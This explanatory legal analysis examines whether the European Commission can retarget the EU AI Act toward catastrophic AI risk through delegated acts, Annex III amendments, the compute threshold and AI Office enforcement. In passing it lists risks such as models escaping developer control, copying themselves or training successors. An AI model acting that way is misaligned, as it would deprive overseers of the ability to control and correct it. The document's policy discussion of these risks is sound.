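# Can the EU AI Act Be Redirected Toward Catastrophic Risk Without New Legislation? Delegated Acts, Amendment Powers and the AI Office

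## What does the AI Act regulate, and what would it mean to retarget it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in every member state and also binds foreign companies that offer AI on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU legislation, including this Act, and later carries it out. A regulation like this one becomes law only if the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the national governments, agree on the same text.

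The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. According to europeansources.info, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Parliament and the Council have since amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

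The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act without new legislation from Parliament and the Council. Retargeting the Act here means using that power to redirect its rules and their enforcement toward catastrophic risk, which is the risk of very large-scale harm from highly capable AI, for example through mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. How much would have to change depends on what the Act already covers, which differs sharply between its two halves.

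### Systems and models

The older half covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, and sorts them by intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The same software can therefore fall under strict rules or none, depending on what the provider sells it for.

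The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. The Omnibus added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It has applied only since 2 December 2026.

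High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as toys and medical devices. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, the AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside assessment before sale. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, such as employment and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, record logs, control data quality and arrange for human oversight.

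Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes. Users must be told that a chatbot is a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Other systems have no specific requirements. They made up 85% of AI systems according to an estimate from the time of the proposal, cited in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The newer half covers general-purpose AI models, and its rules do not depend on intended purpose. Under the Act, a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. It is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many applications. The large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral are the standard examples. Article 53 imposes certain documentation and copyright duties on all providers of such models. Providers of a smaller class, systemic-risk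 models, have extra duties under Article 55, chiefly to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 51 determines which models belong to that class, largely through a presumption based on the amount of computation used in training.

None of this was in the 2021 proposal. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) treats that text as a record of how Brussels understood AI risk before ChatGPT. Parliament and Council added the chapter on models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but Agence Europe reported from the final negotiations in December 2023 that Parliament's approach appeared to have won. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the final Act a hybrid. Most of it is product safety law, but they see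 its treatment of general-purpose AI as a shift from reacting to harms toward anticipating them.

### Is the Act really about present harms?

People who want the Act retargeted usually assume that its drafters had present harms in mind, such as biased hiring tools, unfair credit scores and intrusive surveillance. This is nearly right for Annex III. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists 25 uses, counting each lettered entry as one and critical infrastructure, which has no letters, as one. Twenty concern systems that identify, assess or sort particular people: applicants for a job, a loan, a university place or asylum, students sitting an exam, suspects, and benefit claimants. The other five are emergency dispatch, the evaluation of evidence, assistance to judges, attempts to influence voters, and safety components in critical infrastructure.

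Only the last of these comes close to addressing catastrophic risk. It covers AI intended as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, where one failure could hurt many people at once. But a model that could help an attacker bring down a power grid is not on the list, since nobody markets it as a safety component.

The model rules, by contrast, address systemic risk. Article 3(65), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, into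 the products that other companies build on a model. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that equal or surpass the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which ties the concept of systemic risk to the frontier.

What counts as a systemic risk under the Act depends on how the word "specific" is read. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) consider three readings in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. If a category of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, very little would qualify, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it were enough that frontier models have the relevant capability, ordinary text generation would count, and nearly any harm from a language model might be systemic. They conclude, against their own preference, that a middle reading prevails, under which a risk is systemic if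 the most advanced models make it much more likely or severe than weaker models do. In their example, an older model may give a would-be attacker a little help with a biological or chemical weapon, but if a frontier model gives far more, that increase makes the risk systemic. This reading fits catastrophic risk fairly well but fits discrimination badly, because a weaker model can discriminate as much as an advanced one.

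The Act also contains a list of the dangers its authors had in view. It stands in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law; recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. As the European Commission's *Recital 110* page shows, the text opens with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then turns to dangers that "international approaches" have identified:

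- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control where a model's behaviour departs from human intent
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities
- the effects of interaction and tool use, for instance control over physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
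- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and breaches of privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

Six of these eight items describe catastrophes or ways of causing one. The other two, bias and the combined item on disinformation and privacy, describe the kind of harm Annex III is meant to address.

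Some critics of the model rules have the opposite complaint, that the rules give too little weight to harms people already suffer. The Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025, gives model providers a way to show that they meet their duties. While experts were drafting it, there was considerable tension over whether systemic risk should mean mainly extreme dangers or give equal weight to existing harms. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise, and they dislike it. The Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers can still assess discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights through a more general step, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will happen much.

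So the part of the Act that deals with the most capable models does not need to be redirected toward catastrophic risk, because the legislature already made that one of its targets. The open questions are whether the rules cover the right models and whether the duties are strong enough for the risks the definition includes.

### Who can act, and with what

The AI Office supervises models. It is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and under Article 3(47) every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. The AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it considers dangerous.

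As a rule, only Parliament and Council can amend the Act. The European Commission names two prominent exceptions, the list of uses in Annex III and the compute threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities, both of which it can change by delegated act. A delegated act is a binding measure under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) that amends or supplements non-essential elements of a law. Parliament and Council keep control of the essential elements, meaning the law's basic political choices, and either of them can block a delegated act.

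An implementing act, under Article 291 TFEU, is also binding, but it sets uniform conditions for applying a law and does not change the law itself. For example, the Commission must adopt implementing acts on how to run regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test AI before they sell it.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies or courts. They set out how the Commission interprets the law. For example, its guidelines on prohibited practices include explanations and practical cases.

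Codes of practice are voluntary, and the 2025 Code for general-purpose models matters most here. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, in which the European Union explained its amendments, providers who sign and follow the Code do not gain a presumption of conformity, which would mean that the authorities start by assuming that they comply. Hacker and colleagues write that these providers do gain it, but the European Parliament's researchers also reserve the presumption for harmonised standards, which are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission had made no such request for general-purpose models by October 2026.

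### What applies when

The two halves of the Act also follow different timetables. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they stand after the Omnibus.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against those providers; transparency rules |
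| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

Annex III was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Parliament and Council postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI appeared only in October 2026.

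The delay matters to anyone who hopes to retarget the Act soon. If the Commission added a dangerous use to Annex III tomorrow, no provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements for it before December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market would be exempt until their providers significantly changed the design. The rules for models already apply, although providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

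### Four things that could change

"Retargeting" can refer to any of four changes, and the Commission's powers are not the same for each.

Coverage refers to which systems or models fall under the rules. ESM3, a specialised model for protein biology, is an unclear case because the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include the ability to handle language among their criteria. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the Commission read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, which means classifying it as a systemic-risk model by individual decision. It also proposes rewriting the guidelines, which the Commission can do without anyone else's consent.

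Duties are what the makers of a covered system or model must do. Requiring them to let outsiders test every systemic-risk model before release would change the duties but not the coverage. Adding an entry to Annex III does the reverse. It applies the existing high-risk requirements on logs, data quality and human oversight to more systems, so reformers could widen coverage and still do nothing about the danger that concerns them.

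The risks that makers must look for can change while the companies covered and their duties stay the same. If a revised Code of Practice added a fifth risk to the current four, the same companies would follow the same assessment and mitigation process but run different tests.

The AI Office can also shift its enforcement effort without any change to the Act's text. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission lists what it has been able to do to providers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026: request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and holds these powers in reserve. With some exceptions, the Omnibus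 has also made the Office responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within very large online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks it to step in, the Office must say within four months whether it will. This work takes staff time away from weapons or control risks in frontier models, and the Act largely leaves the Office to decide how to divide that time.

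## How does a delegated act work, and who can stop it?

The AI Office can shift its enforcement effort without anyone's approval, but to change the text of the Act without new legislation, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act. Under Article 290 TFEU (European Union, 2016), delegated acts must be of general application and may amend or supplement only the non-essential elements of a law. The law that grants the power must explicitly define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration.

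A delegated act must have "general application", meaning that it sets a rule for a whole category rather than for one company. Legislation must also explicitly limit the powers it delegates, so the Commission has no general licence to keep the AI Act up to date. Chamon (2021), in *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers*, distinguishes this requirement from the ban on delegating essential elements. A power could therefore be invalid because it covers too important a matter or because the law describes it too loosely.

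A power to supplement a law is also different from a power to amend it. Only a power to amend lets the Commission rewrite or delete the law's text. The Court of Justice applied this distinction in *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14) in 2016. A law on EU infrastructure funding had empowered the Commission to "detail" certain funding priorities, and the Commission did so by adding a new part to one of the law's annexes. The Court annulled the measure because a power to detail is a power to supplement, so the Commission should have put the priorities in a separate act and left the law's text unchanged.

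Most of the delegated powers in the AI Act are powers to amend it, but a few are not. The Omnibus added one that lets the Commission exempt AI in regulated products from certain duties. The article describes it as a power to supplement the Act, but a recital to the Omnibus lists it among powers to "amend". The article prevails over the recital, so the Commission would be wise to use a separate act.

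Implementing acts offer no way around these limits. *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU’s Climate Ambition?* (Eckes and Mähönen, 2026) discusses a case in which two campaign groups tried to use a review of Commission measures to challenge the EU's climate targets. The General Court, the lower of the two relevant EU courts, ruled against them on 2 September 2026. Eckes and Mähönen had expected this outcome because a power to implement legislation does not let the Commission rewrite it, even indirectly.

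### From draft to entry into force

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure for the AI Act. The Commission first consults experts designated by each member state, who advise but do not vote. Parliament and the Council get the documents when these experts do and can send staff to the meetings, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 173*, on delegated powers. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.

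The Commission then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously. The act has no legal force yet. The two institutions have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Either institution can block the act alone, but neither can amend it, and the majorities required are demanding. Article 290 TFEU requires a majority of all 720 members of Parliament, not only of those who vote, so an objection needs 361 votes and every absence or abstention helps the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority of 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Article 238 TFEU sets this threshold higher than for ordinary legislation because the Council would not be voting on a Commission proposal.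 Eight governments can therefore prevent a Council objection by declining to support it.

A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects by a large majority, while a Commission proposal to amend the AI Act needs approval from both. This difference is the procedure's main appeal for anyone who wants to redirect the Act.

The EU's classification of nuclear power and gas as sustainable investments shows how delegated acts work in practice. In 2020, Parliament and the Council passed the Taxonomy Regulation, a law defining which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable. It left the technical criteria to delegated acts.

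| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 | The Commission sends a draft to national experts |
| 9 March 2022 | It adopts the delegated act, which opens the period for objections |
| 6 July 2022 | Parliament votes on an objection, which fails |
| 4 August 2022 | The act enters into force |
| 1 January 2023 | The act starts to apply |

The law firm Linklaters gives the last two dates. The delegated act entered into force just under five months after adoption, partly because the Taxonomy Regulation allows four months for objections, while the AI Act allows three. In Parliament, 278 members voted to object and 328 voted against objecting. An objection needed 353 votes, a majority of Parliament's 705 members at the time, so outnumbering the opponents would not have been enough by itself.

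Preparation time is harder to predict than the objection period because Article 97 sets no time limit on preparation. In the nuclear case, the Commission adopted the act ten weeks after the first draft, but it had commissioned expert reports on nuclear power well before writing that draft.

If the Commission notified a delegated act under the AI Act on 1 February 2027, Parliament and the Council could object until 1 May, or until 1 August if either asked for more time. EU acts usually enter into force 20 days after publication, so with the extension the act would enter into force in late August 2027. That delay would not matter for a new use in Annex III, where the requirements start only in December 2027, but it would matter for the compute threshold.

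Parliament and the Council did not give Article 97 an emergency procedure, which in some EU laws lets an urgent delegated act take effect at once and leaves objections for afterwards. If tests showed next month that models below the compute threshold could help someone build a weapon, the Commission could speed up a change to the threshold only by persuading both institutions to waive their right to object. EU law does not require the objection period to be three months. For delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation, which the EU amended in the same Omnibus, it is two months, with a possible two-month extension.

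Parliament or the Council can also revoke a power at any time, by the same majorities. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published, or on a later date specified in the decision, and does not affect delegated acts already in force. If Parliament revoked the power because it regretted a new compute threshold, the threshold would stay in place and the Commission could no longer correct it by delegated act.

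The original powers run for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before the term ends, so by about the end of October 2028. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end, roughly by the end of April 2029. The side-by-side comparison in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 97* shows that the Omnibus left this term unchanged and gave the two new powers their own term, starting on 27 July 2026. Parliament and the Council amended the article this year but withdrew none of the original powers.

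### What the powers cover

Article 97 lists fourteen powers. Recital 173 describes the twelve original ones, and the Omnibus contains the other two.

| Provision | What the Commission can change |
|---|---|
| Article 2(13), added in 2026 | Which duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products it can limit because product law already gives equivalent protection |
| Article 6(6) | The conditions under which an Annex III system does not count as high-risk, by adding or modifying them |
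| Article 6(7) | The same conditions, by deleting them |
| Article 7(1) | The list of high-risk uses in Annex III, by adding or modifying uses |
| Article 7(3) | The same list, by removing uses |
| Article 11(3) | The technical documentation for high-risk systems (Annex IV) |
| Article 30(2), added in 2026 | The codes that show which types of AI an outside assessor is qualified to assess (Annex XIV) |
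| Article 43(5) | The procedures for assessing high-risk systems before sale (Annexes VI and VII) |
| Article 43(6) | Which Annex III systems need an assessment by an outside body |
| Article 47(5) | The content of the declaration in which a provider states that its system complies (Annex V) |
| Article 51(3) | The compute threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators for classifying systemic-risk models |
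| Article 52(4) | The criteria for designating systemic-risk models (Annex XIII) |
| Article 53(5) | The methods for measuring and calculating what model providers must document |
| Article 53(6) | The technical documentation for models and the information for companies that build on them (Annexes XI and XII) |

Ten of the fourteen powers concern high-risk systems, the half of the Act that deals least with catastrophic risk. The other four concern general-purpose models. Two of these affect which models count as posing systemic risk, and two affect documentation requirements.

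The Commission can also use several of these powers to weaken the Act. It can remove uses from Annex III, add conditions under which a system is exempt from the high-risk rules, and limit duties that overlap with product law. Lighter rules for hiring software do not make any model safer, though someone who thinks the Act focuses too much on present harms might count them as retargeting.

The Commission cannot use a delegated act to change:

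- The prohibitions in Article 5. Parliament and the Council had to legislate to add the ninth.
- The definitions in Article 3, including those of systemic risk and general-purpose AI model. The Omnibus rewrote the definition of "safety component", again by legislation.
- The exclusions in Article 2, for instance for systems that serve only military purposes. The new power in Article 2(13) sits in the same article but does not touch them.
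- The area headings of Annex III. The Commission can add uses under the existing eight and cannot create a ninth.
- The duties of providers of systemic-risk models in Article 55.

A recent judgment makes it look unlikely that the Commission could claim an implied power to change something on this list. Under EU climate law, certain industrial plants lose 20% of their free emission allowances if their emissions exceed a benchmark and the operator has not submitted a climate neutrality plan. The Commission had the power to set the benchmarks, but in 2024 it also issued a binding decision telling the German authorities which plants exceeded them. Two chemical companies sued.

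The General Court annulled the decision on 2 December 2026 as far as it concerned their plants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's German-language press release *Kostenlose Zuteilung von Treibhausgasemissionszertifikaten (2026–2030)* (2026). The Commission could supplement the law with benchmarks, but it had no express legal basis for deciding which plants exceeded them. It had no implied power to do so either, because the member states could identify the plants themselves and the rules worked without the Commission's help. The AI Act avoids this particular problem because it expressly empowers the Commission both to change the compute threshold and to designate individual models. But the court's reasoning counts against more inventive uses of the Act, because a power to set the criteria for a duty does not include other powers just because they would make the duty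 effective.

### How courts police the limits

The EU courts can still annul a delegated act that survives the objection period. Member states and EU institutions can ask them to do so, and companies and individuals can too under certain conditions.

A dispute over migrants at sea did much to shape the law on essential elements. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control, allowed "additional measures governing surveillance" that supplemented its non-essential elements. In 2010 the Council used this clause to adopt a decision setting rules for sea patrols under Frontex, the EU border agency. The rules let border guards stop, search and seize ships and take the people on board to another country, and set out where patrols should preferably land people they had rescued. Parliament sued, and the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the whole decision in *Judgment of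 the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012), *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10).

The case arose under an older procedure, but Article 290 contains the same principle. The Court held that the legislature cannot delegate provisions that require political choices, and it gave two reasons why the patrol rules required them. First, writing the rules meant weighing conflicting interests, and the guards' powers would vary greatly depending on the outcome. Second, those powers interfered so much with the fundamental rights of the people on the ships that the legislature had to be involved.

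The Court rejected the Council's argument that the legislature may decide for itself which elements of a law are essential. That decision must rest on objective factors that judges can review, and it depends on the field in question. An express delegation in the AI Act is therefore not automatically valid. A company that opposed a new compute threshold could argue both that the Commission had misused its power and that Parliament and the Council should never have delegated the matter.

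That argument would probably fail against an ordinary update to the compute threshold or Annex III. "Political choice" is a vague test, since nearly every regulatory threshold involves one, but such an update differs from the patrol rules. Those rules filled a gap in the Code, which didn't cover what guards could do to people. For the compute threshold and Annex III, Parliament and the Council chose the subject, set the criteria and attached the duties in advance. They also cited risks such as weapons and loss of control as reasons for the model rules. The argument would be much stronger if the Commission used, for example, its power over documentation to require developers to get a licence before training a model.

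In the same case, the Council argued that Parliament could not sue because it had not opposed the patrol rules when it had the chance. The Court replied that political scrutiny does not replace judicial review. Parliament should therefore still be able to challenge a delegated act in court if it did not object within the three months allowed by Article 97.

The Court of Justice of the European Union treated even the part of the Council's patrol rules titled "Guidelines" as binding. The text described these guidelines as non-binding, but they formed part of an operational plan that patrols had to follow. The Commission should expect the same treatment if it issues AI Act guidelines that companies in fact have to obey.

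The EU courts can also annul a delegated act that contradicts an essential element of the law it is based on, as they did in *Dyson v Commission* (T-544/13 RENV). An EU directive required energy labels to tell consumers how much energy an appliance consumes during use. In 2013 the Commission adopted a delegated act on vacuum cleaner labels that had manufacturers test machines with an empty dust container. Dyson objected that people don't vacuum with a permanently empty machine. The company lost at first, but the Court of Justice held on appeal that "during use" was an essential element that the Commission had to respect, and the General Court annulled the act in November 2018.

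A similar problem could arise under the AI Act, where the threshold is supposed to identify models with high-impact capabilities. A court would give the Commission considerable discretion in choosing a measure, but Dyson's objection could apply to one with no plausible connection to capabilities. The case also shows how slow court review can be, since the labelling rules were annulled five years after they were adopted.

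The nuclear and gas act is the best evidence that a delegated act can survive bitter political controversy. The German Bundestag's note *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025* records that Austria sued on 7 October 2022 and that the General Court dismissed the case almost three years later. The act was in force throughout the case, in which Luxembourg supported Austria and nine governments, including those of France, Poland and Finland, supported the Commission.

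In *Austria v Commission* (T-625/22), the General Court found that the legislature had properly conferred the power and that the Commission had stayed within it, according to the press release *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The Court held that the Commission was entitled to conclude that nuclear power has near-zero greenhouse gas emissions and that renewables cannot yet meet demand continuously and reliably. It also found that the Commission had taken enough account of reactor accidents and radioactive waste, and did not have to consider sabotage, armed conflict or the spread of nuclear weapons. It rejected Austria's arguments about drought and climate hazards as too speculative.

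The standard of review explains much of this result. NucNet, a nuclear industry news agency, quotes the Court's finding that Austria had not shown a "manifest error of assessment". Under that standard, judges ask only whether the Commission's conclusion was plainly untenable on the evidence, not whether they would have reached it themselves. Here the Commission could point to extensive expert studies.

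The European Renewable Energies Federation (EREF, 2025) called the judgment "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear" and complained that it gives the Commission broad leeway on politically sensitive matters. This overstates the Commission's freedom, because the Taxonomy Regulation had told the Commission to decide which activities qualify and had laid down the test. But EREF is right about the stakes, since few questions in European energy policy are more political than whether nuclear power is green, and the Court let the Commission answer that question by delegated act.

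The courts' deference could be quite useful for addressing catastrophic AI risk. Nobody can give a reliable probability that a model will help someone make a pathogen or escape its developer's control, so the Commission would find it very hard to act on such risks if courts demanded proof. A court that looks only for manifest errors would probably accept a well-documented judgment from the Commission, especially one that relied on the scientific panel. The same deference would also protect a decision to raise the threshold on the same evidence.

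Austria has appealed against the judgment, as Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power* (2025) reported in November. No ruling on the appeal had emerged by early December 2026. Austria argues that the General Court applied the wrong standard of review, that the Commission broke important procedural rules, and that the act settles fundamental issues that Article 290 reserves for the legislature. An appeal can concern only points of law, but the first and third arguments bear directly on what the Commission may do by delegated act. If Austria wins on either, companies will have better grounds to challenge any ambitious use of the powers in the AI Act.

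Courts can also rule against the Commission for failing to adopt a delegated act. An EU law on biocides, which are products such as disinfectants and pesticides for non-agricultural use, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, and in *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14) the General Court held in 2015 that it had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission argued that it first had to assess the economic impact, but the Court found that this did not excuse it from meeting the legislature's deadline.

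That remedy would be hard to use against a Commission that declined to retarget the AI Act, because most of the fourteen powers allow the Commission to act without requiring it to. The Commission must update the compute threshold "when necessary", but that phrase leaves it much discretion. The power with a firm date is the new one in Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying which duties on AI in regulated products can be limited.

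## Can the list of high-risk uses be extended to catastrophic risks?

Article 7, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, lets the Commission add or modify a high-risk use in Annex III only if two conditions hold. The provider must intend the system for use in one of the areas that Annex III already lists. The system must also threaten health and safety, or fundamental rights, at least as much as the systems already on the list.

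The eight areas are biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment and the management of workers; access to essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls the list of uses exhaustive.

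### How the Commission must compare risks

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a small chance of mass death can weigh as much as a common but lesser harm. Article 7 does not specify which of the listed uses a new one must match in risk. Annex III already includes software that detects cheating in exams, and if that is the benchmark, almost any use of AI that could credibly lead to mass casualties would meet it. There is a good case that a tool that could help someone make a pathogen is as risky as even the most dangerous entry, safety components in critical infrastructure.

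When it compares risks, the Commission must take eleven criteria into account. They affect a proposal about catastrophic risk in different ways.

| Criterion in Article 7(2) | Effect on a proposal about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| (a) Intended purpose | Unhelpful where the danger comes from misuse |
| (b) Extent of actual or likely use | Weak for specialist tools with few users |
| (c) Data processed, especially sensitive personal data | Mostly irrelevant |
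| (d) Autonomy, and whether a human can override the system | Favourable, above all for agents |
| (e) Harm already caused, or significant concerns about likely harm | Mixed |
| (f) Potential extent of harm: its intensity and the number of people affected | Strongly favourable |
| (g) People's dependence on the outcome | Favourable for infrastructure, otherwise weak |
| (h) Imbalance of power, or vulnerability towards the deployer | Mostly irrelevant |
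| (i) Whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse | Favourable, but no more than for other harms |
| (j) Benefits of the system | Unfavourable for tools of great scientific value |
| (k) Protection that other EU law already gives | Depends on the sector |

The criteria on personal data, dependence and vulnerability fit cases where a person deals with an institution, such as applying for a job or claiming benefits. The victims of an engineered pathogen would have no such relationship with whoever used the tool to design it.

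Irreversibility is of limited help in singling out catastrophic risks, because criterion (i) says that no outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easy to reverse. The criterion therefore treats a discriminatory job rejection the same way as a pandemic.

Criterion (e) clearly gives more weight to harm that has already occurred. But it also covers "significant concerns" about likely harm, which reports can demonstrate, so the Commission could rely on model evaluations and near misses without waiting for a disaster.

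The Commission has to consider all eleven criteria, but none is a requirement in itself, and it can give severity the most weight. Courts would probably defer to a well-documented comparison. The Commission has much less latitude on the area condition, because whether a system belongs to one of the eight areas is largely a question of what the law means, which judges decide for themselves.

### An agent that operates an electricity grid

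Electricity supply falls under critical infrastructure, so an AI agent that runs a grid satisfies the area condition. Such an agent may not need a new entry, because Annex III already lists safety components in the supply of electricity.

The boundary of that entry is not very clear. On the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that detects anomalies and supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. A system that forecasts grid imbalances at, say, 15-minute intervals is not, although the Commission concedes that errors could affect grid stability and disrupt supply. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage and leaves the operators to switch loads is also excluded. The Commission's reason in both cases is that the system has no direct link to the harm or no direct safety function.

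An agent that switches the loads itself has that direct link. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also strengthened the case for covering it. Systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation do not qualify as safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A provider therefore could not avoid the rules by marketing the agent as an efficiency tool.

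Under the Commission's reading, the entry has several gaps. It covers only operators that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. It excludes oil and hydrogen, safety components in nuclear energy production, and tools used only for cybersecurity.

Article 7 could close some of these gaps. The "safety component" wording and the choice of sectors are part of the listed use, not the area heading, so the Commission could add an entry for any agent that controls electricity supply, or for cybersecurity tools that protect the grid. It could also add oil and hydrogen, since the directive covers both. Nuclear safety systems are harder to add because the Commission derives their exclusion from the directive, to which the Act's definition of critical infrastructure refers, and no delegated act can rewrite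 that definition. On this reading, Annex III cannot cover AI that keeps a reactor safe.

### Biological design tools and automated AI research

A biological design tool proposes proteins or genetic sequences with properties that the user specifies. The Commission could show that the potential harm is severe by citing the number of people a pathogen might kill. But none of the eight areas covers science, medicine or biotechnology.

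The essential services heading covers health only through decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a public service or how urgently to send an ambulance. Critical infrastructure offers a somewhat better argument, because the Critical Entities Resilience Directive extends to the health sector, including companies that develop medicines. But an entry on that basis would cover tools meant for designated pharmaceutical companies and not the same software offered to anyone else. It would also be hard to describe designing a molecule as managing or operating infrastructure.

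Even if there were a suitable heading, many biological tools would still be excluded, because Article 2(6) exempts systems that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Commission may be able to reach some of the underlying models through its separate power to designate systemic-risk models.

A system that automates AI research, by planning experiments, writing code and training new models with little human help, also falls under no heading in the list. The employment heading covers software that recruits, assigns or monitors workers, but not software that does their work. The heading for critical digital infrastructure includes cloud services and data centres, but it covers only AI that helps keep them physically safe. A system that uses a data centre's computers to build its own successor is therefore not high-risk, although the draft guidelines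 do class a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk.

The risk condition is also harder to satisfy for automated research than for a biological tool, because automated research does not injure anyone directly. The harm would come from a later model that people could not control. Criterion (d), on autonomy and human override, supports listing such systems. An opponent would reply that Article 7 concerns the risk that the system itself poses, and that the rules for models should deal with its successor.

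### A general assistant used for cyberattacks

A general assistant is hard to add to the list because of its intended purpose. At least some of the damage it could help cause falls under an existing heading, since attackers may target a power grid or a water supply. But the test in Article 7(1) is where the provider intends the system to be used, and mainstream providers forbid using their systems for attacks.

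In the general part of its draft guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. If the Commission listed attacks on infrastructure as a high-risk use, the entry would apply to companies that openly sell attack tools, but few of those companies would submit to an EU conformity assessment. The entry would not cover an assistant with the same abilities whose terms of service forbid hacking.

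The draft guidelines do make it harder for providers to disclaim uses already on the list. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. DLA Piper (2026) calls this in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many providers promote their products for recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions.

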